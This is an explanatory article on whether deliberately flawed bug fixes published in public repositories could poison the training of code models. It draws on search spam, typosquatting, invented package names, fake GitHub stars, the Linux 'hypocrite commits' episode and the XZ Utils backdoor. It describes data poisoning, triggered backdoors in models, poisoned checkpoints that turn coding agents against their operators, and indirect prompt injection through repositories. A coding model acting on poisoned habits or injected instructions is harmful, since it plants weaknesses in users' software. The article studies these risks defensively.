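# Could Fake Bug Fixes Planted in Public Code Change How Future Code Models Behave?

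## What a fake bug fix is and how it could reach a model

Code models are language models that write, complete or repair software, and some work as agents that edit files and run commands. They learn largely from published code, much of which comes with a history of bug fixes showing which lines were changed and why. Anyone can publish a bug fix, so a person who wanted future models to write insecure code might publish fixes that look sound but aren't, and wait for model developers to collect them for training.

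Whether that would work, and whether anyone would notice, depends on several steps that researchers have mostly studied one at a time. The discussion below covers only published work and describes no method of attack.

### Bugs, commits and merges

On 31 December 2008 a version of the Zune, Microsoft's portable music player, froze and stayed frozen until the next day. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* traces the failure to a few lines that turn a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year. The lines form a loop. As long as more than 365 days remain, the program subtracts the length of the current year and moves on to the next, except that in a leap year it does so only if more than 366 days remain. On the last day of a leap year exactly 366 remain. That is too many for the loop to stop and too few for the subtraction to happen, so the program goes round forever. (The arithmetic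 is easy to get wrong: Princeton CITP's own walk-through starts from a count of 10,592 days, and the right figure is 10,593.)

Readers soon offered repairs in the comments under Make's *Cause of ZUNE leapyear problem* (2008). One repair deleted the leap-year test, which cures the freeze but gives the wrong date. With 366 days left, the program subtracts 366 and stops, but by then it has moved on to 2009 with a day of 2008 still to run. Another reader spotted the mistake, and a correct version followed that compares the days remaining with the actual length of the year. The blog post *Leap year and the Zune* (2009) notes that a test on the last day of any leap year would have caught the original bug immediately. The bad repair would pass that test if it checked only that the program finishes, so the test would also need to check the date.

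That reader could have submitted the repair to a public project in a few standard steps. Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. A commit is a recorded change to those files. GitHub, a site that hosts many public repositories, says a commit records who made the change and when, usually with a short message. The diff is the set of lines that the change adds and removes. Someone without permission to change the project can copy it, commit a change to the copy and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to take the change into their own code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a workflow in which people discuss the diff line by line, automated tests and scans run against it, and a maintainer who is satisfied merges it, which makes it part of the project.

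A fake bug fix is a code change whose author claims to be correcting a fault but deliberately adds or leaves a security weakness. The Zune repair was an honest mistake, and it produced a wrong date rather than a security weakness, but it looked like a fake fix. It addressed a real fault with a short diff and a truthful description, and it introduced a new fault that a reader finds only by working through a case the description leaves out.

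### How a code model learns

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage. The developer runs the model over large amounts of text and code, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or fragments. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the one that actually came next more likely. This procedure doesn't label code as good or bad, so if a file contains an insecure line, the model is trained to predict that line. As an example of the amount of code available, *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes The Stack, a public dataset whose first version held six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages.

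Mid-training continues in the same way on a smaller, selected set of data. The term is recent and loosely defined. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses its own working definition, a phase that is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, falls between them, and mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with general data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the stage at which developers strengthen chosen skills, including coding. Bug fixes matter more here than their small share of the world's code would suggest, because developers can turn them into worked examples. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes mining real pull requests from GitHub and converting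 them into tasks that pair a description of a problem with the edit that resolved it.

Post-training then shapes the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, by examples or by reward. The examples can also include pull requests. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training examples that include merged pull requests from hundreds of thousands of repositories. In training by reward, the model writes its own repairs and the developer scores them. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers had an agent write a patch for a real project, ran the project's tests on the result, and gave a pass-or-fail reward. This pushes a model towards code that works, but towards secure code only as far as the tests check security. A test that checked only whether the Zune starts up would give the bad repair full reward.

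### Poisoning, with and without a trigger

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what the trained model does. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes both inserting new samples and modifying existing ones, and classes direct tampering with a model's parameters separately as model poisoning. Planting a fake bug fix is data poisoning because the attacker never touches the model. Poisoning can also happen after pretraining. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) used in post-training could turn coding agents against the people running them.

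A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned and that otherwise lies dormant. This makes backdoors hard to find by ordinary testing, but it also makes the attack harder to carry out. NIST points out that the attacker must influence both the training data and the input when somebody uses the model.

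Untriggered poisoning has no such second requirement. It aims to shift a model's ordinary behaviour on some kind of task, whoever is asking. Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, gives the example of someone filling the web with pages claiming that lettuce cures cancer, until a model repeats the claim to anyone who asks about treatment. The equivalent for code would be a model that tends to leave out a safety check when it writes a certain kind of function. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found that several common defences, designed for attacks with triggers, have significant limitations against untriggered poisoning.

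The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions here suggest. "Targeted poisoning" often means an attack on particular queries with no trigger, but one of NIST's examples of it for language models involves queries containing a trigger word. An experiment's method is therefore a safer guide to the kind of attack than the name the paper gives it.

### The links that must all hold

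For a fake bug fix to end up as a weakness in somebody's software by way of a model, seven things have to happen.

1. Someone publishes the fix, either in a repository of their own or as a proposed change to another project.
2. The fix survives review, where there is any. A maintainer may reject a pull request, but nobody has to approve what people put in their own repositories.
3. A model developer, or whoever supplies the developer's data, collects it.
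4. It passes the screening that removes duplicates, poor-quality files and, in some cases, code with recognisable faults.
5. Training on it, probably along with others like it, changes what the model does.
6. The change survives the training that comes afterwards.
7. The model writes insecure code for users, and the code reaches their software without a person or a tool catching it.

The links affect one another. A developer who collects only merged pull requests relies on the maintainers' judgement, while one who collects whole repositories also takes in code that only its author has read. NIST acknowledges that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult. The last link depends on whether users check the model's code. Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 537 technology workers and managers in which 76% said AI code is more secure than human code, and people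 who believe this seem unlikely to check it closely. They also note that studies disagree on whether people who use AI assistants write less secure programs.

As an illustration, if each of the seven links held half the time, independently of the others, fewer than one fix in a hundred would get all the way through (0.5 to the seventh power is about 0.008). The one-half is invented, and independence is a poor assumption, because whatever gets a fix past a human reviewer may also help it past an automatic screen. The calculation also follows only one fix, while an attacker can publish many and the model may need many before it changes at all. It is still a useful reminder not to read too much into a single result. In an experiment that starts by putting poisoned samples into a training set, the first four links are assumed to hold, so even strong findings on the fifth give no information about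 how often the others hold.

### Three different aims

Someone who poisons training data might want to make the model worse at everything. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who openly hope to make chatbots useless. Another attacker might want a model that is still good at programming but writes insecure code for one kind of task. A third might want a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears.

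Results about one of these aims are weak evidence about the others. General degradation is the easiest to notice, because a model that has become worse at programming scores worse on tests its developer already runs. A fake bug fix would have to teach a model to write code that works but is insecure, and showing that bad data lowers quality doesn't show that this is possible.

The difference between backdoors and habits is less obvious and matters more here. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which Mirjalili summarises, found that as few as 250 planted documents could be enough to create a backdoor, but people often quote that number as if it applied to poisoning in general. A backdoor's rare trigger appears in almost no honest training examples, so the planted documents have little to compete with. An insecure way of doing a common task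 competes with every honest example of that task, so there is good reason to expect it to need more planted documents, though only experiments can show how many more. Conversely, successfully planting a habit doesn't show whether a behaviour can stay hidden until a trigger appears.

The two also need different measurements. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, this rate is informative by itself as long as an unpoisoned model would almost never show the planted behaviour. For a habit, it can be badly misleading. Suppose an unpoisoned model writes insecure code on 40 of 100 test tasks and a poisoned one on 46. The attack success rate is 46%, but the models differ by only six tasks, which could easily be chance in a test that small.

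### Honest mistakes and attacks on a model in use

A baseline of 40 in 100 is plausible. Ji and colleagues collect several measurements, including a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. About 40% of the programs contained weaknesses from a standard list of the most dangerous ones. In a later study of 452 Copilot snippets from real projects, Fu and colleagues found weaknesses in 32.8% of the Python snippets and 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets. Ji and colleagues also tested five models themselves, using prompts that other researchers had designed to bring out bugs, and almost half the resulting snippets had bugs. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of the current rate.

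These results occurred without deliberate poisoning. Ji and colleagues attribute them partly to the many honest mistakes in public repositories, and they cite work showing that vulnerabilities in training data carry over into a model's output. This makes the fifth link more believable, since models evidently can pick up insecure patterns from public code. But honest mistakes are numerous and uncoordinated, so we can't infer from their effect whether one person could add enough flawed code to steer a model in a chosen direction. They also make deliberate poisoning harder to detect, because an auditor who finds that a model often writes a particular weakness can't conclude from that alone that anyone planned it.

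Poisoning is also easy to confuse with what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, probably because both attacks can begin with a public repository. Prompt injection involves no training. A coding agent reads files, web pages and documentation as it works, and it can treat text in them as instructions. NIST attributes this to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN group, in which a repository that looked clean exposed a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to this sort of manipulation. Prompt injection leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts only agents that read the planted text at risk. A poisoned model carries the change into unrelated projects, and deleting the fake fix from the repository doesn't repair models that have already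 trained on it.

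## Search spam, lookalike packages and other earlier manipulation

Long before code models existed, people published material to mislead software that collected it automatically. Search engines were the first big target, and later targets included package registries, GitHub's popularity counts and chatbots. Few of these cases involved training a model and none involved a fake bug fix, but they give figures on how little such material costs to publish and how long it stays up.

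### Search spam

A search engine may find millions of pages that match a query, and it has to rank them. Google's original ranking algorithm, PageRank, relied on links. *A Taxonomy of Hyperlink Hiding Techniques* (2013) explains that PageRank treats a link to another person's page as a recommendation. A page ranked higher if many pages linked to it, and a link from a highly ranked page counted for more. This worked while people added links for their own readers, but a high rank was worth money, and spammers started adding links purely to raise a page's rank.

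Some spammers built link farms, which *A Survey on Web Spam Detection Methods* (2012) describes as networks of pages that link densely to one another, so that they may score well even when their content has nothing to do with the search. Others hid links where human visitors wouldn't see them, or posted them in comments on other people's sites. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) describes a trick that exploited sites that published records of where their visitors came from. A spammer visited such a site while falsely giving their own page as the origin, and the published record then linked to that page even though the site's owner hadn't recommended it.

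Search engines responded by trying to discount links like these. *Ranking pages and the topology of the web* (2011) said people widely believed by then that Google had adjusted PageRank to catch link farms. Google later said that it had cut spam links by almost half during 2017, although Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report* (2018) said it was unclear how Google had measured this. In 2018 Google introduced a machine-learning system that it now calls SpamBrain. Google (2020) reported finding more than 25 billion spammy pages a day in 2019, and Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report* gives 40 billion a day for 2020. Google (2023) said SpamBrain had detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and 200 times as many as when it launched.

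These numbers are hard to interpret because they rise both when spammers publish more and when Google gets better at spotting spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 2021 Web Spam Report* (2022) notes that Google has said since 2019 that its search results are 99% free of spam. Google can only count the spam it recognises, but even if the true figure is a few points lower, most spam pages presumably get almost no visitors.

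Spammers can tolerate that failure rate because another page costs them almost nothing, while Google has to process every page its crawler finds. By 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *SpamBrain Flexes In Google's 2022 Web Spam Report*, SpamBrain could reject pages during crawling, so Google didn't have to index them first. Google hasn't eliminated spam, though, and in 2020 it described spam on hacked sites as still rampant.

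Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report* quotes Google's definition of spam as an attempt to mimic the signals of high-quality content without providing the quality. A fake bug fix would also fit this definition, because its author imitates the short diff and sensible explanation of an honest one. However, mistakes are easier to undo in search than in a trained model, because Google can remove a spam page later if it misses it at first.

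### Lookalike packages

Much of the code programmers use comes in ready-made packages, which they download by name from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). In typosquatting, an attacker uploads a malicious package under a name close to a popular one and waits for somebody to mistype or misread it. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) reports that a user called HackTask uploaded 40 such packages to npm in July 2017. It also describes a PyPI package called jeIlyfish, which imitated the real package jellyfish by replacing the first l with a capital I. The fake package stole SSH and GPG keys, which programmers use to log in to servers and to sign their work.

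npm published a notice about one of HackTask's packages in August 2017 and new rules for package names that December, going by the dates in *SpellBound* (2020), a paper on defending against typosquatting. But registries still did little checking of their own. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) found that as of August 2019 none of the three registries it studied claimed to run automatic analysis or manual review. They relied on users to find and report malware.

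*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days; a few packages that lasted for years pulled up the average. The longest-lived, at 1,216 days, came from an attacker who had taken over an abandoned package. The study covered malicious packages of all kinds, not just lookalikes. It couldn't include packages that nobody had found yet, so the real times may well be longer.

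A dataset builder who took a complete copy of these registries once a month would have collected more than half of the malicious packages before any public report, because the median package was up for 67 days. Real crawls are far from complete, and a report of a malicious package doesn't reach everyone who already has a copy. Still, removing malicious packages within a couple of months is quick enough to spare many users but too slow to keep the packages out of a monthly snapshot.

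Registries have become more active since then. *CHASE* (2026) recounts that PyPI temporarily suspended new uploads in March 2024 after a mass upload of lookalike malware. Even so, a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times.

### Package names that models invent

Code models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. A squatter can register one of those names and wait for someone to install the package, rather than relying on a typing mistake. Researchers call this slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that invented names accounted for 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

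*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models and almost 200,000 answers. The models' rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%. The best did no better than the best model of 2024, so most of the improvement since then came from DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, catching up with the commercial ones. Newer models have since overtaken all five. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that people run on their own machines. It found rates between zero and 10% on routine coding prompts but 40% to 73% on prompts built to provoke the mistake, so any single rate depends heavily on the prompts used.

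The measured rate of invented package names also depends on how they are counted. The name in a program's import line can differ from the name of the package to install. For example, a Python program with the line "import cv2" needs a package called opencv-python. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import lines as inventions and checked names against out-of-date lists. Fixing these and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

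All five models invented the same 104 names, and more than half of those were one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that the models may share training data in which people refer to packages by informal names, or that they may all overextend the same naming conventions. Churilov's data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but the first would be worrying because mistakes in public text could then reach several companies' models at once.

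Attackers don't seem to be rushing to register invented package names. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. Churilov had also published the list of shared names by accident, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts squatters. Publication had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to detect anything less than a jump from about 1% of names being registered to about 10%.

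Slopsquatting exploits a mistake the model already makes, inventing package names, and involves no data poisoning. It could still interfere with training indirectly, because one proposed remedy trains models to stop inventing names and uses the package registry to decide which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name, that training would treat it as real. Churilov's 25 registrations suggest that this is possible but currently rare.

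### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. Programmers use star counts to choose software, and researchers use them to choose projects to study. Merchants therefore sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods. It found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so the study removed repositories that probably hadn't sought the stars. That left 18,617 repositories that seemed to have run fake-star campaigns.

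Nobody can check directly whether a star is fake, so He and colleagues tested their method indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. About 90% of the repositories it flagged had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. The names of most of the deleted repositories suggested they were posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think they were probably malware.

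Fake-star campaigns grew quickly. In July 2024, about one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had one. Some accounts split their activity almost evenly between starring and forking, probably because their owners sold both, so forks aren't a safe substitute for stars.

Yet the fake stars did little to promote the repositories. In the archive that He and colleagues used, which covered five programming languages, only 78 of the repositories reached GitHub's Trending page. Only 229 had links to packages in a registry. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the next month and 0.03% the month after, but the relationship later turned slightly negative. These are correlations, and maintainers who buy stars may also be bad at attracting users. The accounts that gave fake stars also rarely opened pull requests or commented,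 which are harder to fake convincingly.

The weak promotional effect is only partly reassuring for someone collecting training data, because a repository can pass a minimum star count even if its stars attracted no users. Deletion probably does more to keep these repositories out of training data. About 84% of them had less than ten days between their first and last recorded activity, and when He and colleagues looked for the deleted ones in World of Code, a large archive of public code, they found only a small portion. But most of these repositories were crude malware, and inconspicuous, plausible bug fixes would give GitHub much less reason to delete them.

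### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, is aimed at AI training itself, whereas the people described so far wanted visitors, installations or reputation. Its organisers said they wanted to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, and they asked website owners to help feed faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. According to Futurism, the material included code with logic errors and other bugs, and a source in the project claimed that its members worked for major US AI companies. At the time nobody knew how many websites would take part.

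Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since measured some of this in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and had three people check a sample by hand. Of 164 code samples, 109 (66.5%) had at least one defect, most often broken logic or misuse of a real programming interface. They didn't check ordinary code in the same way, so it isn't clear how much worse this is than normal. They also ran the code through a public set of filters for training data, which accepted 93.6% of it and 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub.

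Passing a filter helps the organisers only if their code reaches it, and there is little evidence that it does. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on, and found 14 captures of Poison Fountain's output from January to June 2026. All 14 came from the project's own feed. The one independent website they identified as serving the material didn't appear in the archive. AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what those collect, so the total number of captures could be much higher. However, the filters in the test belong to a dataset built from code repositories, so faulty code on a web page would enter that dataset only if somebody also put it in a repository.

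Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the material, and no one has measured its effect on any model. The best evidence that this sort of junk can get into training data comes from a different tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a released training dataset, after searching two of the dataset's crawls, which together contain more than 443 million documents.

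Even if someone measured an effect from Poison Fountain, it would be weak evidence about fake bug fixes, because the organisers want models to get worse in general, not to write working code that is insecure.

### Web pages written for chatbots

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* recounts that chatbots soon repeated the ranking. According to the account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), Google's Gemini app, the AI answers in Google Search and ChatGPT all gave the false ranking in less than 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

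This almost certainly had nothing to do with training data, despite the title of that blog post. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains that chatbots sometimes search the web while they answer. A day is far too short for a company to collect an article, train a model on it and release the result. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so Germain's page had no real competition.

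Errors in live search results can be corrected just as quickly. On the day the blog post appeared, a reader reported asking Grok, another chatbot, the same question. Grok described the stunt, including the fake championship, because other sites had by then written about it.

In a second, less harmless case that year, members of a Reddit group devoted to misleading AI systems posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this for a while. The summary later dropped the claim, which suggests that it came from live search, as in the first case, although AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it an attack on language models. Reddit took no action against the group, saying its posts were obviously satire. Google has since changed its spam policy to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers, and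 says this only clarifies rules it already enforced.

Planting text for training is less likely to work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments planted on other people's web pages would end up in training data, using a simulation in which nothing was posted. About 3.4% of pages in a Common Crawl sample had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that dataset builders use. Together, these rates give about 0.13% of all pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the paper's reference dataset.

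The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do, because it counts every page with comments as open to planted text, although some require an account and many have moderators or spam filters. Google reported in 2018 that it had cut user-generated spam in its search results by 80%, so site owners and search companies have some experience with this problem.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The text shifted the models' preferences, but ordinary instruction training afterwards removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one about eleven times larger kept less than 15%. Insecure coding habits might last longer or fade faster than these brand preferences.

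### How soon an attacker finds out

Much of the skill in these older kinds of manipulation probably came from trial and error, since people could see whether an attempt had worked. A search spammer can check a page's rank and try something else if it hasn't changed. A typosquatter can see downloads or stolen passwords coming in. Germain knew by the next day that his article had worked. When some chatbots suggested it might be a joke, he added a line saying it wasn't satire, and they seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

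Someone who poisons training data gets very little feedback. They have to wait, probably for months, until a developer has collected the data, trained a model and released it. FineWeb, for example, draws on crawls only up to June 2025, so it can't contain anything from Poison Fountain, which started later, even if the material could pass the filters. If the released model writes secure code, the attacker can't tell whether the developer never collected the fake fixes, filtered them out or trained on them without effect. If it writes insecure code, it might have made the same mistakes without the fake fixes.

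This should deter anyone who needs a quick return, which includes most criminals who steal passwords or cryptocurrency. It's less of an obstacle for people with political motives or a lot of patience. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026 without any public evidence that an earlier one had affected a model.

The missing feedback is also a problem for defenders. Registries learned about malicious packages largely from users who noticed something wrong and reported it. He and colleagues show a malware repository on GitHub where an apparent victim had posted a warning for others. A programmer who gets an insecure function from a code model has no comparable way to trace it to a bug fix that a stranger published a year earlier.

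## Whether open-source review stops harmful fixes

A maintainer who reviews a pull request may be the only person besides its author to read the change closely before other people use it. Maintainers review code mainly to catch honest mistakes, and they miss a fair number. The share they catch is a useful guide to how many fake bug fixes they would catch, but it is probably too high, since an honest author doesn't try to hide the fault.

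### What reviewers check in a small fix

Much of the evidence comes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, which they later withdrew, describes how changes get into the kernel. A contributor emails a patch, which is a diff with an explanation, to the maintainers of that part of the kernel. They check it by hand or with tools and apply it if they think it's valid. The kernel's stable versions have stricter rules. A fix must be tested, obviously correct and no more than 100 lines long, and it must fix only one real bug.

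The reviewer of a small fix has to judge whether the bug exists, whether the change fixes it, and whether the change breaks anything else. From the diff alone, the reviewer can often settle only the second question, and the bad Zune repair would have passed on that point.

Checking that a bug exists can be laborious. In a comment on Edge's *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021), a reader called wtarreau pointed out that the reviewer has to repeat the analysis the patch's author supposedly did. If everyone who handled a patch had to do that, wtarreau argued, the kernel would barely have got past its early versions.

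Linux kernel developers save time by trusting one another. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions, described this in emails reproduced in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the "Hypocrite Commits" Paper* (2021). About 4,000 people contribute each year, and about 1,000 of them are new. When a trusted colleague passes on a batch of changes, Kroah-Hartman doesn't review them again. He doesn't expect such colleagues to be right every time, only to be around to fix what goes wrong. That's a sensible way to handle honest mistakes, but someone who had planted a flaw wouldn't want to fix it.

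### How often honest fixes are wrong

Wu and Lu examined kernel vulnerabilities listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue, for which they could find both the commit that introduced the weakness and the commit that fixed it. Small fixes, defined as patches that changed fewer than 30 lines and added no features, had introduced 138 of them, or 9.8%. In one example, a single added line seemed to correct how the kernel released a device it had finished with. Another function then used and released the same memory, and the resulting weakness stayed in the kernel for five years.

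The 9.8% is the share of vulnerabilities that began as small fixes. The share of small fixes that introduced a vulnerability is almost certainly far lower, because the kernel has accepted an enormous number of small fixes. However, the count of 138 includes only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found and catalogued.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes to released versions of Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. Depending on the system, at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. The study is old, and "incorrect" covers much more than security, but the results are evidence against assuming that an accepted fix is nearly always sound.

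Sometimes a later change brings back a weakness that developers had already removed. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) collects 76 commits that did this in open-source software, along with the commits that later fixed the weaknesses again. These examples don't show how often this happens.

Bugs that get past review can remain for a long time. Pebblebed, a venture capital firm, analyzed 125,000 kernel bugs and found that they went unnoticed for 2.1 years on average. The figure covers bugs of every origin, not just those introduced by a fix. Still, anyone who copies the kernel's code presumably gets quite a few uncorrected faulty fixes.

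### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested kernel review with deliberately flawed patches. They wanted to know whether an outsider could get a vulnerability into open-source software by sending a small patch that seemed to improve it. They called such patches, a kind of fake bug fix, "hypocrite commits."

Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work*, describe a safeguard meant to keep the flawed patches from going beyond email. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, the researchers would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct one.

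The University of Minnesota disclosure, which came out the following April, gives a fuller and rather different account of what happened. Five patches went out from two anonymous addresses. One was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. They had meant another to contain a flaw, but it turned out to be correct, and the maintainers merged it. (The paper nevertheless presented it as one of its three cases.)

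The remaining three patches had real planted flaws. Maintainers recognised one as nearly identical to somebody else's patch, which they had accepted and then removed in 2019 because it created a vulnerability. The reviewers of the other two missed the planted flaw but objected to something else in the code. The researchers didn't send improved versions, and nobody merged any of the three. By this account the reviewers' objections stopped the patches, so the safeguard was barely tested.

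Reviewers merged none of the three flawed patches, but they missed the planted flaw in two of them. Neither result is a reliable measurement. The blog post *Software engineering experiments* (2021) points out that three submissions are too few for any meaningful statistics. With two misses in three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of planted flaws that reviewers would miss runs from 9% to 99%. With no merges, the interval for the share they would merge runs from 0% to 71%. Even these intervals assume that the patches were a random sample, but the researchers chose them by hand, for one project.

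The experiment also ended too early to show whether a real attacker could have dealt with the objections and succeeded on a second try, or whether another round of review would have exposed the planted flaw. The three patches do show that reviewers can read a short fix closely enough to find other faults and still miss the planted one.

### The ban and the audit

The experiment caused an argument as soon as Lu described it on Twitter in late 2020. A more serious dispute began on 6 April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher, Aditya Pakki, posted a faulty patch. Edge recounts that one kernel developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. On 20 April Kroah-Hartman accused the university of experimenting on the kernel again. He then told maintainers to reject contributions from the university's addresses by default and prepared to remove 190 earlier ones, with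 68 more to be checked by hand.

Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was wrong. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board stated on 22 April that the recent patches seemed to have come in good faith, according to an LWN report quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The patches came from an experimental bug-finding tool that didn't work very well. Experienced developers who knew about the earlier experiment had looked closely at a suspicious patch and mistaken an honest error for an attack.

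The researchers apologised on 24 April in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021). They admitted that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Two days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, which was due to appear at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They explained that they had experimented on the kernel developers without consent and didn't want the paper to become a model for other research.

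The advisory board then had the university's earlier contributions reviewed again. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results for all 435 commits:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by later commits | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
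| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

This audit is more informative than the experiment that led to it. Maintainers had accepted all these commits, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) affirmed that its researchers had sent them in good faith to address bugs. Excluding the last three rows, 64 of 413 commits (15.5%) were faulty, which is near the bottom of the range that Yin and colleagues found. When the audit began, 39 of the 64 still needed repair. One research group with experimental tools isn't typical of kernel contributors, and the audit counted all faults, not just vulnerabilities, so the rate for dangerous fixes should be lower.

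The audit also took a lot of work. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board thanked 85 developers for their help. The developers had to reread every commit to tell the good from the bad, even though they knew which university the commits came from, and without a disclosure they would have had no reason to start.

### XZ Utils

The attacker in the XZ Utils case went to much more trouble than the Minnesota researchers. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and for years one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful changes. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about the slow pace of development and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer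 and took over the project's releases. In February 2024, more than two years after the first contributions, Jia Tan published a version containing a backdoor. (This was a backdoor in the ordinary sense, a hidden way into a computer, and not a behaviour learned by a model.)

Code review played no part in the discovery. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated and reported the backdoor to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test and development versions of Linux systems.

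By then the attacker had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, so the backdoor didn't have to pass independent review. Reaching that position took years of real work, which makes this a slow way to place even one piece of code in a training set. But Freund found the backdoor because it slowed down a program in use. A fake bug fix published only for models to learn from might never run on anyone's machine, in which case nobody could discover it by accident that way.

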